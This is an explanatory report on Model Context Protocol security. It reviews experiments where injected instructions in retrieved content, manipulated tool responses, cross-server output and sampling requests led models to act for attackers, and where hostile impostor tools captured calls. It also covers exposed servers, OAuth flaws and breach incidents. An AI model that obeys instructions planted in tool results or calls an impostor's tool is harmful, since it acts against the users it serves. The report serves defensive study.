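Some of the judgements behind MCP's ratings are doubtful, and another team could reasonably have given different scores. The researchers write that agents share their whole context with tools, but an MCP server receives only what the client sends. The model can still put too much into a request, which is a narrower problem. The researchers also credit MCP with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from a flood of requests, but the NSA found that MCP has no means of isolating services and advised organisations to add sandboxes themselves.

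The ratings are more useful for finding where a protocol lacks a control than for choosing between protocols, because a shop that needs a refund tool can't simply replace MCP with ANP. The researchers then ran an experiment on one such gap in MCP, the missing link between a tool and its provider.

### Maloyan and Namiot's test of MCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure whether MCP's design makes attacks on agents more successful. They analysed the first version of the specification and identified three weaknesses:

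- Nobody verifies what a server claims about its own abilities.
- A server can use a feature called sampling to ask the host's model to write something, and the request can look as if it came from the user.
- Output from one server can influence calls to another, because the model reads everything in one context.

In describing the first weakness, the paper mistakenly lists sampling among the abilities that a server declares. The Model Context Protocol defines sampling as a client feature. The broader point holds, since servers still describe themselves without verification.

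For the experiment, they used servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, plus a fifth server built to behave badly. They ran 847 attack scenarios with three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from two existing test collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137 for MCP. To isolate the protocol's effect, they compared MCP with direct function calls, keeping the tools, malicious text and prompting strategy the same.

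| Type of attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling request | Not applicable | 67.2% | Not applicable |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the effect as an increase of "23–41%", but these figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase, 16.6 points. The attack success rate also rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five, of which Maloyan and Namiot controlled one.

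The experiment doesn't isolate which part of MCP made the model more likely to obey the malicious text. If the tools and the text were the same in both conditions, the model should have read similar words in each. A model that calls ordinary functions can also read all their results in one context, so this weakness is not unique to MCP. The figures don't estimate how often attacks on today's assistants succeed, because the models are two years old and the July 2026 release deprecated sampling, although sampling will keep working for at least twelve months.

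### A proposed extension and its price

Maloyan and Namiot also built AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol. An outside authority issues each server a certificate that lists what the server is allowed to do. Each message contains a timestamp, a nonce (a value used only once) and an HMAC (a hash that only someone with a particular secret key can calculate). The host labels sampling requests with the server they came from and asks the user before data from one server goes to another.

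With the extension, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The extension added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the host had stored the result of the certificate check. Few users would notice this delay, because a language model typically takes at least half a second to respond.

An HMAC offers less accountability than a digital signature. Both sides of the connection need the same key to create and check it, so either could have produced a given message. The payments server could use the HMAC to detect tampering in transit, but Maya's employer could not use it later to prove which side wrote the refund request.

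Separating the servers from one another has a larger cost, which Maloyan and Namiot measured in a test of three settings:

| Data flow between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP requires the user's approval by default, but attacks that spread between servers reportedly succeed 8.7% of the time, the same rate as when data flow is forbidden. Its other checks might explain the drop from 31.7%. If the result instead came from forbidding data flow, the protection also prevented agents from completing about a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The results also assume that users read each approval request carefully, and the researchers did not test attackers who tried to get around AttestMCP.

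The NSA cites this paper in its discussion of tokens, so the two reviews are not fully independent. The NSA also notes that a white paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), raises closely related concerns about trust boundaries and the misuse of agents.

### Who is responsible for the gaps

MCP's maintainers have long held that developers are responsible for some of the security work. The early specification required hosts to obtain a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and it required user approval for sampling requests. But it also said, in a passage the NSA quotes, that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

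Maloyan and Namiot disagree with this division of labour. They examined three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and found that none visibly distinguished a server's sampling request from the user's words. They accept that the hosts could have added a warning but blame the specification for not requiring one. The July 2026 release prompted a similar debate. Maxim Zavodchik, a threat researcher at Akamai, told SecurityWeek that "critical security boundaries are now entirely dependent on how developers implement them." Akamai sells products that protect such servers, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the NSA likewise concluded that MCP's security depends heavily on how disciplined implementers are.

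A protocol can enforce a rule most easily when the other party can detect a breach. The payments server can refuse a request that has no token, but it can't detect whether the host showed Maya an approval box or whether she read it before clicking. The maintainers are therefore right about consent that the host collects. Sampling is similar. A host can already identify which connection a request came from, but no server can check what the host displays. A server can, however, enforce consent that it collects itself. Stripe's server can hold a refund until someone approves it in Stripe's dashboard, whatever the host does.

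OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the *MCP Top 10*, a useful list to apply this test to. The list is still in beta and covers risks in both the protocol and its use. It has no incident counts, so its order is not evidence of how common each risk is.

| OWASP risk | What a protocol could require | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets | Short lifetimes and proof that the sender holds a key | Keeping keys out of code and logs |
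| Permissions that grow over time | Permissions that expire | Deciding how much access a task needs |
| Tool poisoning | Signed tool descriptions and notice of changes | Judging whether a signed description is honest |
| Compromised software components | Signed updates | Checking the code inside them |
| Command injection | Strict formats for inputs | Writing server code that handles inputs safely |
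| Prompt injection | Labels for the source of each text | Getting the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source |
| Weak authentication and authorization | A valid credential with every remote request | Setting the employer's own limits |
| Missing audit records | Identifiers for the user, agent and task in each call | Storing the records and reading them |
| Unapproved "shadow" servers | A verifiable identity for each server | Finding servers that staff set up without permission |
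| Sharing too much context | Separation between servers by default | Keeping private details out of requests |

The protocol could help most with authentication. It could require a credential for every remote call, tie each tool to a verified provider and limit token lifetimes, because the receiving side can check all of these. It could do much less about the customer's note on order 1182, because labeling the note as the customer's words would help only if the model or the host acted on the label.

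Stricter rules would also burden developers whose tools need little protection. For example, requiring a login for every server would make a public weather server harder to build and use. MCP could instead require credentials only for tools that spend money, change records or reveal private data. Someone would then have to decide which tools those are, and a client could not safely rely on an unverified server to classify its own tools.

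## Experiments on whether agents call the right provider's tool

An unverified server also writes the text that a model uses to choose between tools. Suppose Maya's employer connects a delivery company's server to the shop's assistant, and this server lists a tool called `create_refund`, as the payments server does. Maya asks for the $40 refund, and the model sends the call to the delivery company. Tool-provider misbinding occurs when a call meant for one provider's tool goes to another's, as it does here.

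The model chooses a tool by its name, description and input schema, which lists what the tool accepts. Whoever runs a server writes all three and can copy them word for word from another server. In the July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol, a tool definition has no field for a verified provider or a signature. The model can tell from a matching schema that a tool will accept an order number and an amount, but not which company will receive them.

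Maya's login doesn't ensure that the call goes to the right company either. Audience binding stops the delivery company from using her payments token at the payments server. But if the model picks the delivery company's tool, the client attaches the token that Maya approved for that company, or no token if the server doesn't require one. Any token it sends is genuine and meant for that server, so every check passes even though the call went to the wrong company.

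The name collisions that the NSA's information sheet warns about also happen by accident. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a user who connected servers for GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian. Both offered a tool called `get_file_contents`. Cursor sent a call meant for Obsidian to GitHub's tool, which requires an `owner` value that Obsidian's tool doesn't need. The user might not have noticed the mistake if both tools had accepted the same inputs.

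### One legitimate server and one hostile server

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often models call the wrong provider's tool when an attacker tries to make them. They connected a client to two servers. The legitimate server offered one tool, which fetched a dataset and stored it at a given destination. The hostile server offered another, and its operator had no control over the host, the model, the network or the legitimate server. This setup is realistic, since users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026).

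The researchers varied three features of the hostile tool:

- **Name:** the same as the legitimate tool's, or unrelated.
- **Description:** copied, unrelated, or a version of the original with added claims of approval.
- **Format:** compatible with the request, or valid but with inputs that had nothing to do with the task.

This 2 × 3 × 2 design gives twelve conditions. In each condition, every model received ten differently worded requests for the same task, five times each, for a total of 50 trials per model per condition and 3,000 overall. Half the requests used ordinary wording, and the other half stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

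A trial could end with a call to the hostile tool, a call to the legitimate tool, a request for clarification or no call at all. The two main measures are:

```text
violation rate     = calls to the hostile tool / all trials
clarification rate = requests for clarification / all trials
```

"Clarification" includes trials in which the model declined to choose. No trial ended in a failure to act, so the model called the legitimate tool in every trial that was not a violation or a clarification. The table gives violation rates for five of the twelve conditions, with nonzero clarification rates in brackets.

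| What the hostile tool shared with the legitimate one | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% (20%) | 0% (2%) |
| Name and format | 12% | 40% | 28% | 60% (22%) | 0% (22%) |
| Description and format | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (46%) | 0% (22%) |
| Name, description and format | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% (16%) | 6% (94%) |

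The hostile tool's format made the largest difference. When the tool had a copied name and description but an incompatible format, no model chose it in any of the 250 trials. With a compatible format, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time, even when the request stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 6%.

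The 100% rate is odd. When two tools have the same name, the same description and a usable format, a model has almost nothing to choose by, and a random choice would pick the hostile one about half the time. Something else probably influenced these three models, such as a small difference between the formats or the order of the tools in the list, which the paper's account of the method doesn't mention. If the order was the cause, a different order might have produced a much lower rate. The exact percentages are therefore less informative than the fact that the models had no sound basis for their choice.

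*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit in programs that select tools by their descriptions. The programs had to choose between one genuine tool and eight impostors with copied descriptions. Even the better-performing program picked the genuine tool only about 11% of the time, the rate expected from random choice.

### Why a shared name was rarely enough

When a hostile tool shared only its name with the right provider's tool, the models called it once in 250 trials. They also considered the description, which was unrelated to the request, and the input format, which didn't fit it. When the input format did fit, four of the five models chose the hostile tool in some trials, even though its description was still unrelated.

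The hostile tool didn't need to share the legitimate tool's name either. When it had an unrelated name, a compatible format and claims of approval in its description, DeepSeek V3 chose it in 50% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. A host that checked only for duplicate names would miss these cases.

The safe result for an incompatible format also depended on there being only one hostile tool. When Anbiaee and colleagues used ten, each with a copied description and the same or nearly the same name as the real tool, GPT-5.4 made the wrong choice in 34% of trials. In some conditions, though, DeepSeek V3 chose hostile tools less often when there were more of them.

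### Why a request for clarification does not identify the provider

Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked for clarification when the two tools looked alike, which is much safer than silently calling the wrong one. But if Maya were asked to choose between two tools called `create_refund` with the same description, she would have to guess which company each one belonged to, unless the host also showed her a trustworthy name for each provider. The experiment ended once the model asked its question, so it didn't measure how often people would answer correctly.

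People who see such questions all day may stop reading them. Even when only the legitimate tool could accept the request, Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 22% of trials with a copied name and description. With ten hostile tools, it asked every time.

Consistent choices don't show that a model is safe either. The researchers also repeated requests to see whether a model made the same choice each time. When the tools' names, descriptions and formats all matched, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 were consistent because they chose the hostile tool every time. A developer who got the same answer five times would learn little without checking which server had received the calls.

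### Whether the protocol is at fault

Anbiaee and colleagues attribute the failures to MCP itself, because it doesn't require each tool to be linked to a verified provider. The results support part of this argument. Models from five developers all had trouble, and a more careful model could ask for help but could not find information that was missing from the tool list.

However, the host had some of that information, because it knows which connection supplied each tool. The November 2025 text from Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended only that names should be unique within a server. The July 2026 text added advice that hosts label tools from different servers, but the paper cites the June 2025 version. A test comparing labelled with unlabelled tools could have shown how much of the problem a host can solve without changing the protocol.

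The researchers did not test provider-bound identity either. The client did not receive a verified provider name or enforce a rule about it in any of the twelve conditions. Their recommendation is reasonable given the results, but they did not measure how many wrong calls it would prevent.

The rates also may not apply elsewhere, because the experiment used one task in a laboratory client and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. A payments application that asked for approval and showed the provider's name might do much better. The 50 trials came from only ten requests, so they are not independent. Even if they were, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

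The experiment therefore shows that names, descriptions and formats can't prove identity. It doesn't show how often misbinding happens in ordinary use, or that only a change to MCP could prevent it.

### Labels and verified names

The easiest defence is for the host to add the provider's name to each tool's name, as in `payments.create_refund` and `delivery.create_refund`. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a similar change in OpenAI's coding agent, where name collisions were becoming more likely as users connected more servers. The host can also use these labels to enforce rules outside the model, such as sending refund requests only to the payments server.

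The label has to come from the host's own settings because MCP allows dots in tool names, so the delivery company could name its own tool `payments.create_refund`. An MCP proposal on tool name format allows such hierarchical names, but they are only a naming convention.

The shop's employer also needs to know who runs the server behind a label. The MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, helps with this. Its maintainers launched it as a preview in September 2025, and their documentation still describes it as one. An entry contains a server's name, location and instructions for running it, but the registry doesn't host the server's code.

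Each name begins with a namespace that the publisher must prove it controls. According to Model Context Protocol, someone who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can publish under `io.github.alice`, while only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. A company can instead use its web domain. It places a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then signs a login with the matching private key. The payments company could publish as `example.payments/refunds`, and the delivery company couldn't use that namespace unless it controlled the domain or its key.

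The registry also verifies the link between an entry and the software package it points to. Each type of package has its own verification method, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*.

A publisher who controls a namespace isn't necessarily trustworthy, since a stranger can register a domain that resembles the payments company's and pass the same check. The launch announcement from Model Context Protocol (2025) describes server information as self-reported. Maintainers can remove entries that impersonate legitimate services after someone reports them. Under the registry's moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation", and the maintainers leave security scanning to package registries and marketplaces.

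The verified name can also get lost before the model chooses a tool. The Model Context Protocol registry is meant for marketplaces to read directly, not host applications. A marketplace would have to pass the name on, and the host would have to keep it with the server's tools, because the reply to `tools/list` has no place for it.

### When a tool changes after approval

Even if Maya's employer approves the right company's tool, the company can change it later. For example, `create_refund` might take an order number and an amount in June, and the provider might add a field for the customer's full purchase history in July. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a provider, or someone who has taken over its server, gets a harmless tool approved and then makes it harmful.

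MCP lets a server change its tools at any time. A server that supports change notices SHOULD send one, but since July 2026 a client receives them only if it has requested them. Under the same release, described in Model Context Protocol's list of changes, each tool list carries a `ttlMs` value, which suggests how long a client can treat its copy as fresh. These features help clients stay up to date, but a dishonest provider can leave out the notice. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, found in March 2026 that current clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

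Hosts may also try to call a tool that is no longer available. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tested four hosts that kept old conversations after a user removed a server. A model sometimes found the removed tool in the conversation and requested it. None of the hosts checked the request against the current tool list, so they tried the call and it failed.

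*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the MCP Registry. About 51% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions, though many of these changes may have been minor, since even a reworded description counted. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious and considers most of them routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a planned move from a takeover.

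These figures also leave out tool definitions, the part that matters most for a model. The registry doesn't store them, and none of the 72,606 version records in the study contained one. A reviewer therefore can't use the registry to check whether `create_refund` gained a field in July.

### Pinning an approved definition

A host can detect such a change by pinning, which means saving a hash of the definition at the time of approval and comparing it with later versions:

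```text
At approval:          approved = SHA256(name, description, format)
At each new list:     current  = SHA256(name, description, format)
If the two differ:    block the tool and ask for approval again
```

The host needs to put the fields in a fixed order before hashing them, because a different order would give a different hash. The new purchase-history field would change the hash, and the employer could review the field before the assistant used the tool again. Pinning doesn't require the provider's cooperation. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, lists MCP-Scan, an existing scanner that enforces pinning of trusted tools. Kraishan recommends that clients also pin the server's internet host and a hash of its software package.

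Pinning doesn't establish who provided the tool. If the employer approved an impostor's tool, the host would protect the impostor's definition from changes. Even a corrected spelling mistake triggers a new review, so a host that shows only "this tool has changed" may train people to approve everything. Showing them the exact difference would help.

Regular reviews are still useful with pinning. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked an MCP registry for 89 days and found that reviewing servers based on how much they had changed before missed too many changes. Bharti recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also checking all servers periodically.

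A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks, with the software versions fixed. Seven tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates, and three others changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation brought in a different version of another component. The researchers found no evidence of malice, but a hash of the definition would not have detected a change that affected only a tool's behaviour.

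Their own system, ProbeID, looks for such changes by sending a tool test inputs and comparing its answers with trusted ones recorded earlier. When the researchers replaced tools with altered versions, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks that received wrong values from 15 to 9 out of 16. The tests missed changes in two tools, and no such test can detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying data elsewhere. The researchers restrict testing to read-only tools or isolated copies. Each test of the live `create_refund` tool, for example, could pay out real money.

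### Signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding the provider's identity to the pinned definition. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider signs a definition that includes the tool's name, description, format, version number and required permissions. The client then follows these steps:

1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
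2. If the tool is new, it asks the user for approval and saves the version and a hash of the definition.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks the user again.
4. If the version is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks for approval again.
5. If the version is older, it follows a local policy to allow, warn about or block the tool.

The client needs a trustworthy way to get the public key, which could come with the host application or from a registry of keys. In a second form of ETDI, an identity provider issues an OAuth token for a particular tool and version, so one organisation can cancel the credential later. Both forms assume that the user and the host are honest.

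The table compares how these defences respond after the employer has approved `create_refund`.

| Defence | The provider changes the definition | The provider changes only the code behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-qualified name | No warning, because the label stays the same | No warning |
| MCP Registry namespace | No warning, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions | No warning |
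| Pinned hash | The host detects the change and can ask again | No warning |
| ETDI | The host detects the change, checks who signed it and asks again | No warning, unless the provider declares the change |

The signed definition can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests and responses of the service behind the tool. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this would reveal changes to that service. But the provider calculates and signs the hash, so a dishonest provider could change the service and keep the old hash. An honest provider could also change the code without changing the contract, and the hash would stay the same.

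ETDI might not detect the paper's own example of a rug pull. The provider of a wallpaper tool keeps the tool's name and version number but changes the code on the server so that the tool searches the user's documents and uploads some of them. If the signed definition also stayed the same, its signature and hash would still be valid. To stop the tool, the host would have to block its access to the documents, which is a separate control from checking its identity.

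A signature alone would also not have prevented the delivery company from receiving Maya's refund request. The company could sign its own `create_refund` tool, and the client would correctly find the signature valid. The host would still need a rule that refunds go to the payments company. Some later prototypes take a related approach and tie an agent's certificate to the tools it may use.

ETDI would also create work for providers, who would have to protect their signing keys and publish a new version for every change, and for users, who would have to review more approval requests. Its benefit depends on both providers and clients adopting it. If most tools remained unsigned, a host that blocked them all would be much less useful, and one that only showed warnings would leave the decision to people like Maya. The paper points to a trial implementation but reports no measurements of how many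 attacks ETDI stops, how much delay it adds or how carefully people read the approval requests.

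## What internet scans and incident reports show about deployed servers

Signed tool definitions don't protect a server that accepts calls from anyone who finds its address. Two studies from 2026 counted such servers on the public internet. Both scans ended before the July 2026 version of MCP was released, so they cover servers built to earlier versions.

### How Zhou and colleagues counted live servers

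Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP. They found 28,715 candidates, each a distinct combination of internet address and port. A script then sent every candidate the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found that only one was not an MCP server.

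| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who found one of the 3,233 open servers could call its tools. But most of the servers the researchers checked at random were tests or demonstrations without any apparent sensitive data. The researchers don't report the size of this sample, so readers can't work out from the paper what share of open servers had something to protect.

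The researchers link the uneven protection to how quickly MCP's authorization rules changed. Many developers seem to have built only what they needed to get a connection working.

### A closer test of 119 OAuth servers

A server can use OAuth but implement it incorrectly. To look for such errors, Zhou and colleagues chose servers with dynamic client registration, which let them register a test client without asking the operator. With this feature, an unknown application sends its name and redirect address to the authorization server and immediately receives an identifier. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised it.

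The researchers tested 119 of the 1,118 servers. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication and 7 that behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, mainly because of company access controls (316) or failed connections (207).

All 119 had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the study's four categories. The researchers' software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 of them by hand. The paper's counts for individual flaw types add up to 335, not 325, but this doesn't affect the main result.

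OAuth depends on a series of links, such as the one between an application and the address that receives its login result. The four categories are failures of different links.

| Category | Link that failed | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Between an application's identifier and its real owner | 115 (96.6%) |
| Open client environment | Between the start of a login and the program that collects the token, or between the user's approval and the place where the result goes | 102 (85.7%) |
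| Common OAuth mistakes | Between a login result and the address, browser session or single use intended for it | 34 (28.6%) |
| Delegated authorization | Between the user's login at the MCP server and that server's own login at another service | 18 (15.1%) |

Nearly all the registration flaws, those on 114 servers, let an anonymous registrant supply any redirect address. An impostor could therefore register as "Shop Assistant" and receive Maya's authorization code if she approved the application. In another flaw, 12 servers accepted identifiers that nobody had registered.

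The 96.6% figure partly measures how common open registration is, since open registration is designed to accept applications the operator doesn't already know. An impostor would still have to persuade someone to approve the request. The researchers did not take over any real accounts.

The second category concerns clients on users' own machines, which depend on PKCE to protect their logins. But 81 servers did not require PKCE, so someone could start a login without its full protection. Also, 72 servers did not show users the redirect address, so they could not check where their login result would go.

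Delegated authorization applies only to the 81 of 119 servers that log in to another service for the user, so the 18 affected servers are 22% of those that could have had the problem. Twelve servers used PKCE for the first login but not the second. Seven stored the return address for the first login in a value that others could alter in transit. The remaining category contains long-known errors, the most common of which was failing to check the redirect address strictly (28 servers).

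The finding that all 119 servers had a flaw applies only to servers that let strangers register and log in. The researchers selected these servers, about 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan, for having open registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. The figure for that flaw therefore can't apply to the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise open registration. The selection also left out the 316 servers behind company access controls, which may be better protected than the rest.

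### Padilla's tests of live tools

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) also called the tools. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including internet search engines, public logs of web certificates, software package registries and MCP directories. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with software that looks for ten classes of weakness, leaving out tests that might have overloaded a server.

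Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Across all 640, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the server's computer without any access control. A caller who can run commands can usually do whatever the server's own account can do, such as read its files. The count is based mainly on what the tools advertise in their names, descriptions and input formats. Because one server may offer several such tools, the count doesn't show how many servers were exposed.

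The software also flagged possible command injection on 38 servers and "tool poisoning", meaning malicious instructions in a tool's definition, on 47. Padilla treats these counts as estimates because nobody has measured how often the software is wrong. The 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed by hand and reported to the maintainers are a firmer result. At the time of writing, 19 were public and the other 49 were still under embargo to give developers time to fix them. Padilla worked alone, so no second person checked the confirmations.

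Of the 464 servers that replied on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not reply as MCP servers in a second scan three days later. Padilla suggests that many of these were temporary, such as previews that a hosting platform creates automatically or programs on a developer's laptop. A server on a laptop that was asleep during the second scan would also count as gone. Only 9 of the 41 servers with the most severe rating (22%) disappeared, so the riskiest servers were more likely to stay online.

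This turnover makes a web address a poor way to identify a server. A vulnerable server can go offline before its owner learns of the vulnerability, then reappear at another address running the same code. The host's record of the approved address would not link it to the new one.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

The studies' figures of 41% for May and 92% for July measure different things, so they don't show that the share of servers without authentication rose. A server without OAuth may still require an API key.

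| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 servers | 91.8% of 414 servers |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 servers | 22.8% of 464 servers, on 21 July |

On a like-for-like comparison, Padilla found more servers without OAuth but fewer that required no credential at all. The paper's discussion blurs this distinction by calling the 91.8% "unauthenticated". The paper also counts a missing OAuth login as an authentication weakness in itself, which is a harsh standard for a private server with one user and a strong key. But some of the static tokens Padilla reported were empty or easy to guess, so having a token doesn't guarantee much protection.

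The samples differ too. Padilla's sources included directories where developers list their own projects, while Zhou and colleagues relied on two search engines. Padilla also excluded servers that refused the first test messages, which removed many that demand a credential immediately and probably raised the 91.8% figure. The scan by Zhou and colleagues may have a milder form of the same bias, because it kept only servers that gave a valid MCP reply. Because of these differences, the figures can't show whether protection improved or worsened between the two studies.

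Padilla also misdescribes the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues. Besides checking for authentication headers, they tested the login process on 119 servers, reported the confirmed flaws that had practical security impact and obtained nine CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known vulnerabilities. Seven of the nine concern client registration. Padilla's comparison table lists no disclosures for the study, and the text mentions only the header check.

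### Servers that an internet scan can't reach

Neither study covers servers on companies' private networks. If the shop's payments server accepted connections only from the shop's own network, search engines and outside researchers couldn't reach it. Internet scans also miss local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority of all MCP servers. Even the studies' counts of public servers are incomplete. The scanning company Censys found about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026, far more than either study confirmed.

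A private server may be safer because fewer people can reach it, or less safe because its owner relies on the network to keep strangers out. The NSA advises organisations to scan their own networks regularly for MCP servers that lack a login, have known flaws or run without approval. Such scans could show which is true for one organisation, but companies have little reason to publish the results.

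The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) describes a review by the security company OX of 15,465 servers listed in public directories. OX found no vetting by the directories. Some entries pointed to expired domains, which a stranger might be able to register. Others pointed to servers behind consumer tunnels, which are services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet.

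### Three flaws that researchers found first

Scans count missing controls. Individual cases can show whose authority someone could use when a control was missing.

While examining open servers, Zhou and colleagues found one connected to a company's customer-management system. The operator had intended it for internal use but put it on the internet without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The server used its own database access for every request, so callers needed no permissions of their own. The researchers reported the problem and received the identifier CVE-2025-61510. They don't say whether anyone else had read the records, or what the operator changed.

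The second case involved the MCP Inspector, an official tool for testing servers that runs on developers' own computers. Part of the tool, a proxy, starts the servers being tested. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the proxy did not authenticate requests, so an outsider's request could start commands with the developer's rights. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the error as a missing authentication check on a critical function.

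The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The score measures how bad an attack could be, so a flaw can score high without any known victims. *CVE-2025-49596*, a page by the cloud-security company Wiz, dates the first report to Anthropic to 26 March 2025 and a second, independent report to 18 April. The public record appeared on 13 June, with instructions to upgrade to version 0.14.1, which fixed the flaw. The case shows that software on a user's own machine can still need authentication.

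In the third case, there was a login, but it granted too much access. Users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to act for them, which could cover all their code repositories, public and private. The NSA, drawing on a 2025 report by the security company Invariant Labs, describes how a malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. The credential was genuine and carried the user's own authority, but it was not limited to certain repositories or operations.

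The NSA lists this case among risks "identified and/or exploited in the real world", so the listing doesn't establish that anybody lost data. The agency doesn't name a victim or a specific fix. Its general advice is to give each server only the access it needs.

### Mittwald: stolen session tokens

Mittwald, a German web host breached in 2026, offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) reported that an attacker exploited a flaw in this server, compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days.

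The attacker read session tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in. Each token gave access to every project the customer could reach. David (2026) explains in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that a service checks the password and any second factor before it issues a session token, so someone who steals the token can skip both checks.

KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

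| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests the flaw |
| From 23 October | The attacker opens test accounts and behaves much like an ordinary customer |
| 27 October | The attacker exploits the flaw minutes after registering another account |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual activity and switches off the MCP server |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks the affected projects and suspends customer logins |
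| 7 November | Customer logins return, while the MCP server stays offline |

Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. It found no sign that anyone had published customer data. It told affected customers privately whether the attacker had retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes, so the full extent of the harm isn't public.

The stolen tokens carried the customers' own authority, but outsiders can't tell which control failed first. As of 13 November, Mittwald had not disclosed what the flaw was or whether it was in the company's own code or an MCP library. It is clearer that the tokens granted broad access. KIberblick recommends limiting tokens to single projects or to read-only access, which would have reduced the damage but not prevented the theft. Sender-constrained tokens might have been useless to the thief, unless the server also stored the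 keys needed to use them.

Mittwald believes the attacker used AI because the steps in its logs happened quickly, some only seconds apart. Ordinary scripts can work that fast too, and Mittwald did not immediately respond when Martin asked it to distinguish AI from a script.

### Chainstack: one open server in a longer chain

A breach at Chainstack, which runs blockchain nodes for its customers, involved the kind of internal server that internet scans miss. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* summarises the company's report. On 26 October 2026, an attacker got in through a test installation of Grafana, a monitoring program, that still had its default administrator password. The attacker used Grafana to reach internal services, including an MCP server that required no login and had full administrator rights over a development system.

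The attacker later obtained machine credentials, reached parts of the live system on 29 October and queried an account database. Customers' names, email addresses and password hashes may have leaked. Chainstack blocked the access routes on 31 October, then asked customers to reset their passwords and replace their node credentials and API keys. It found no sign that the attacker had exploited a software vulnerability.

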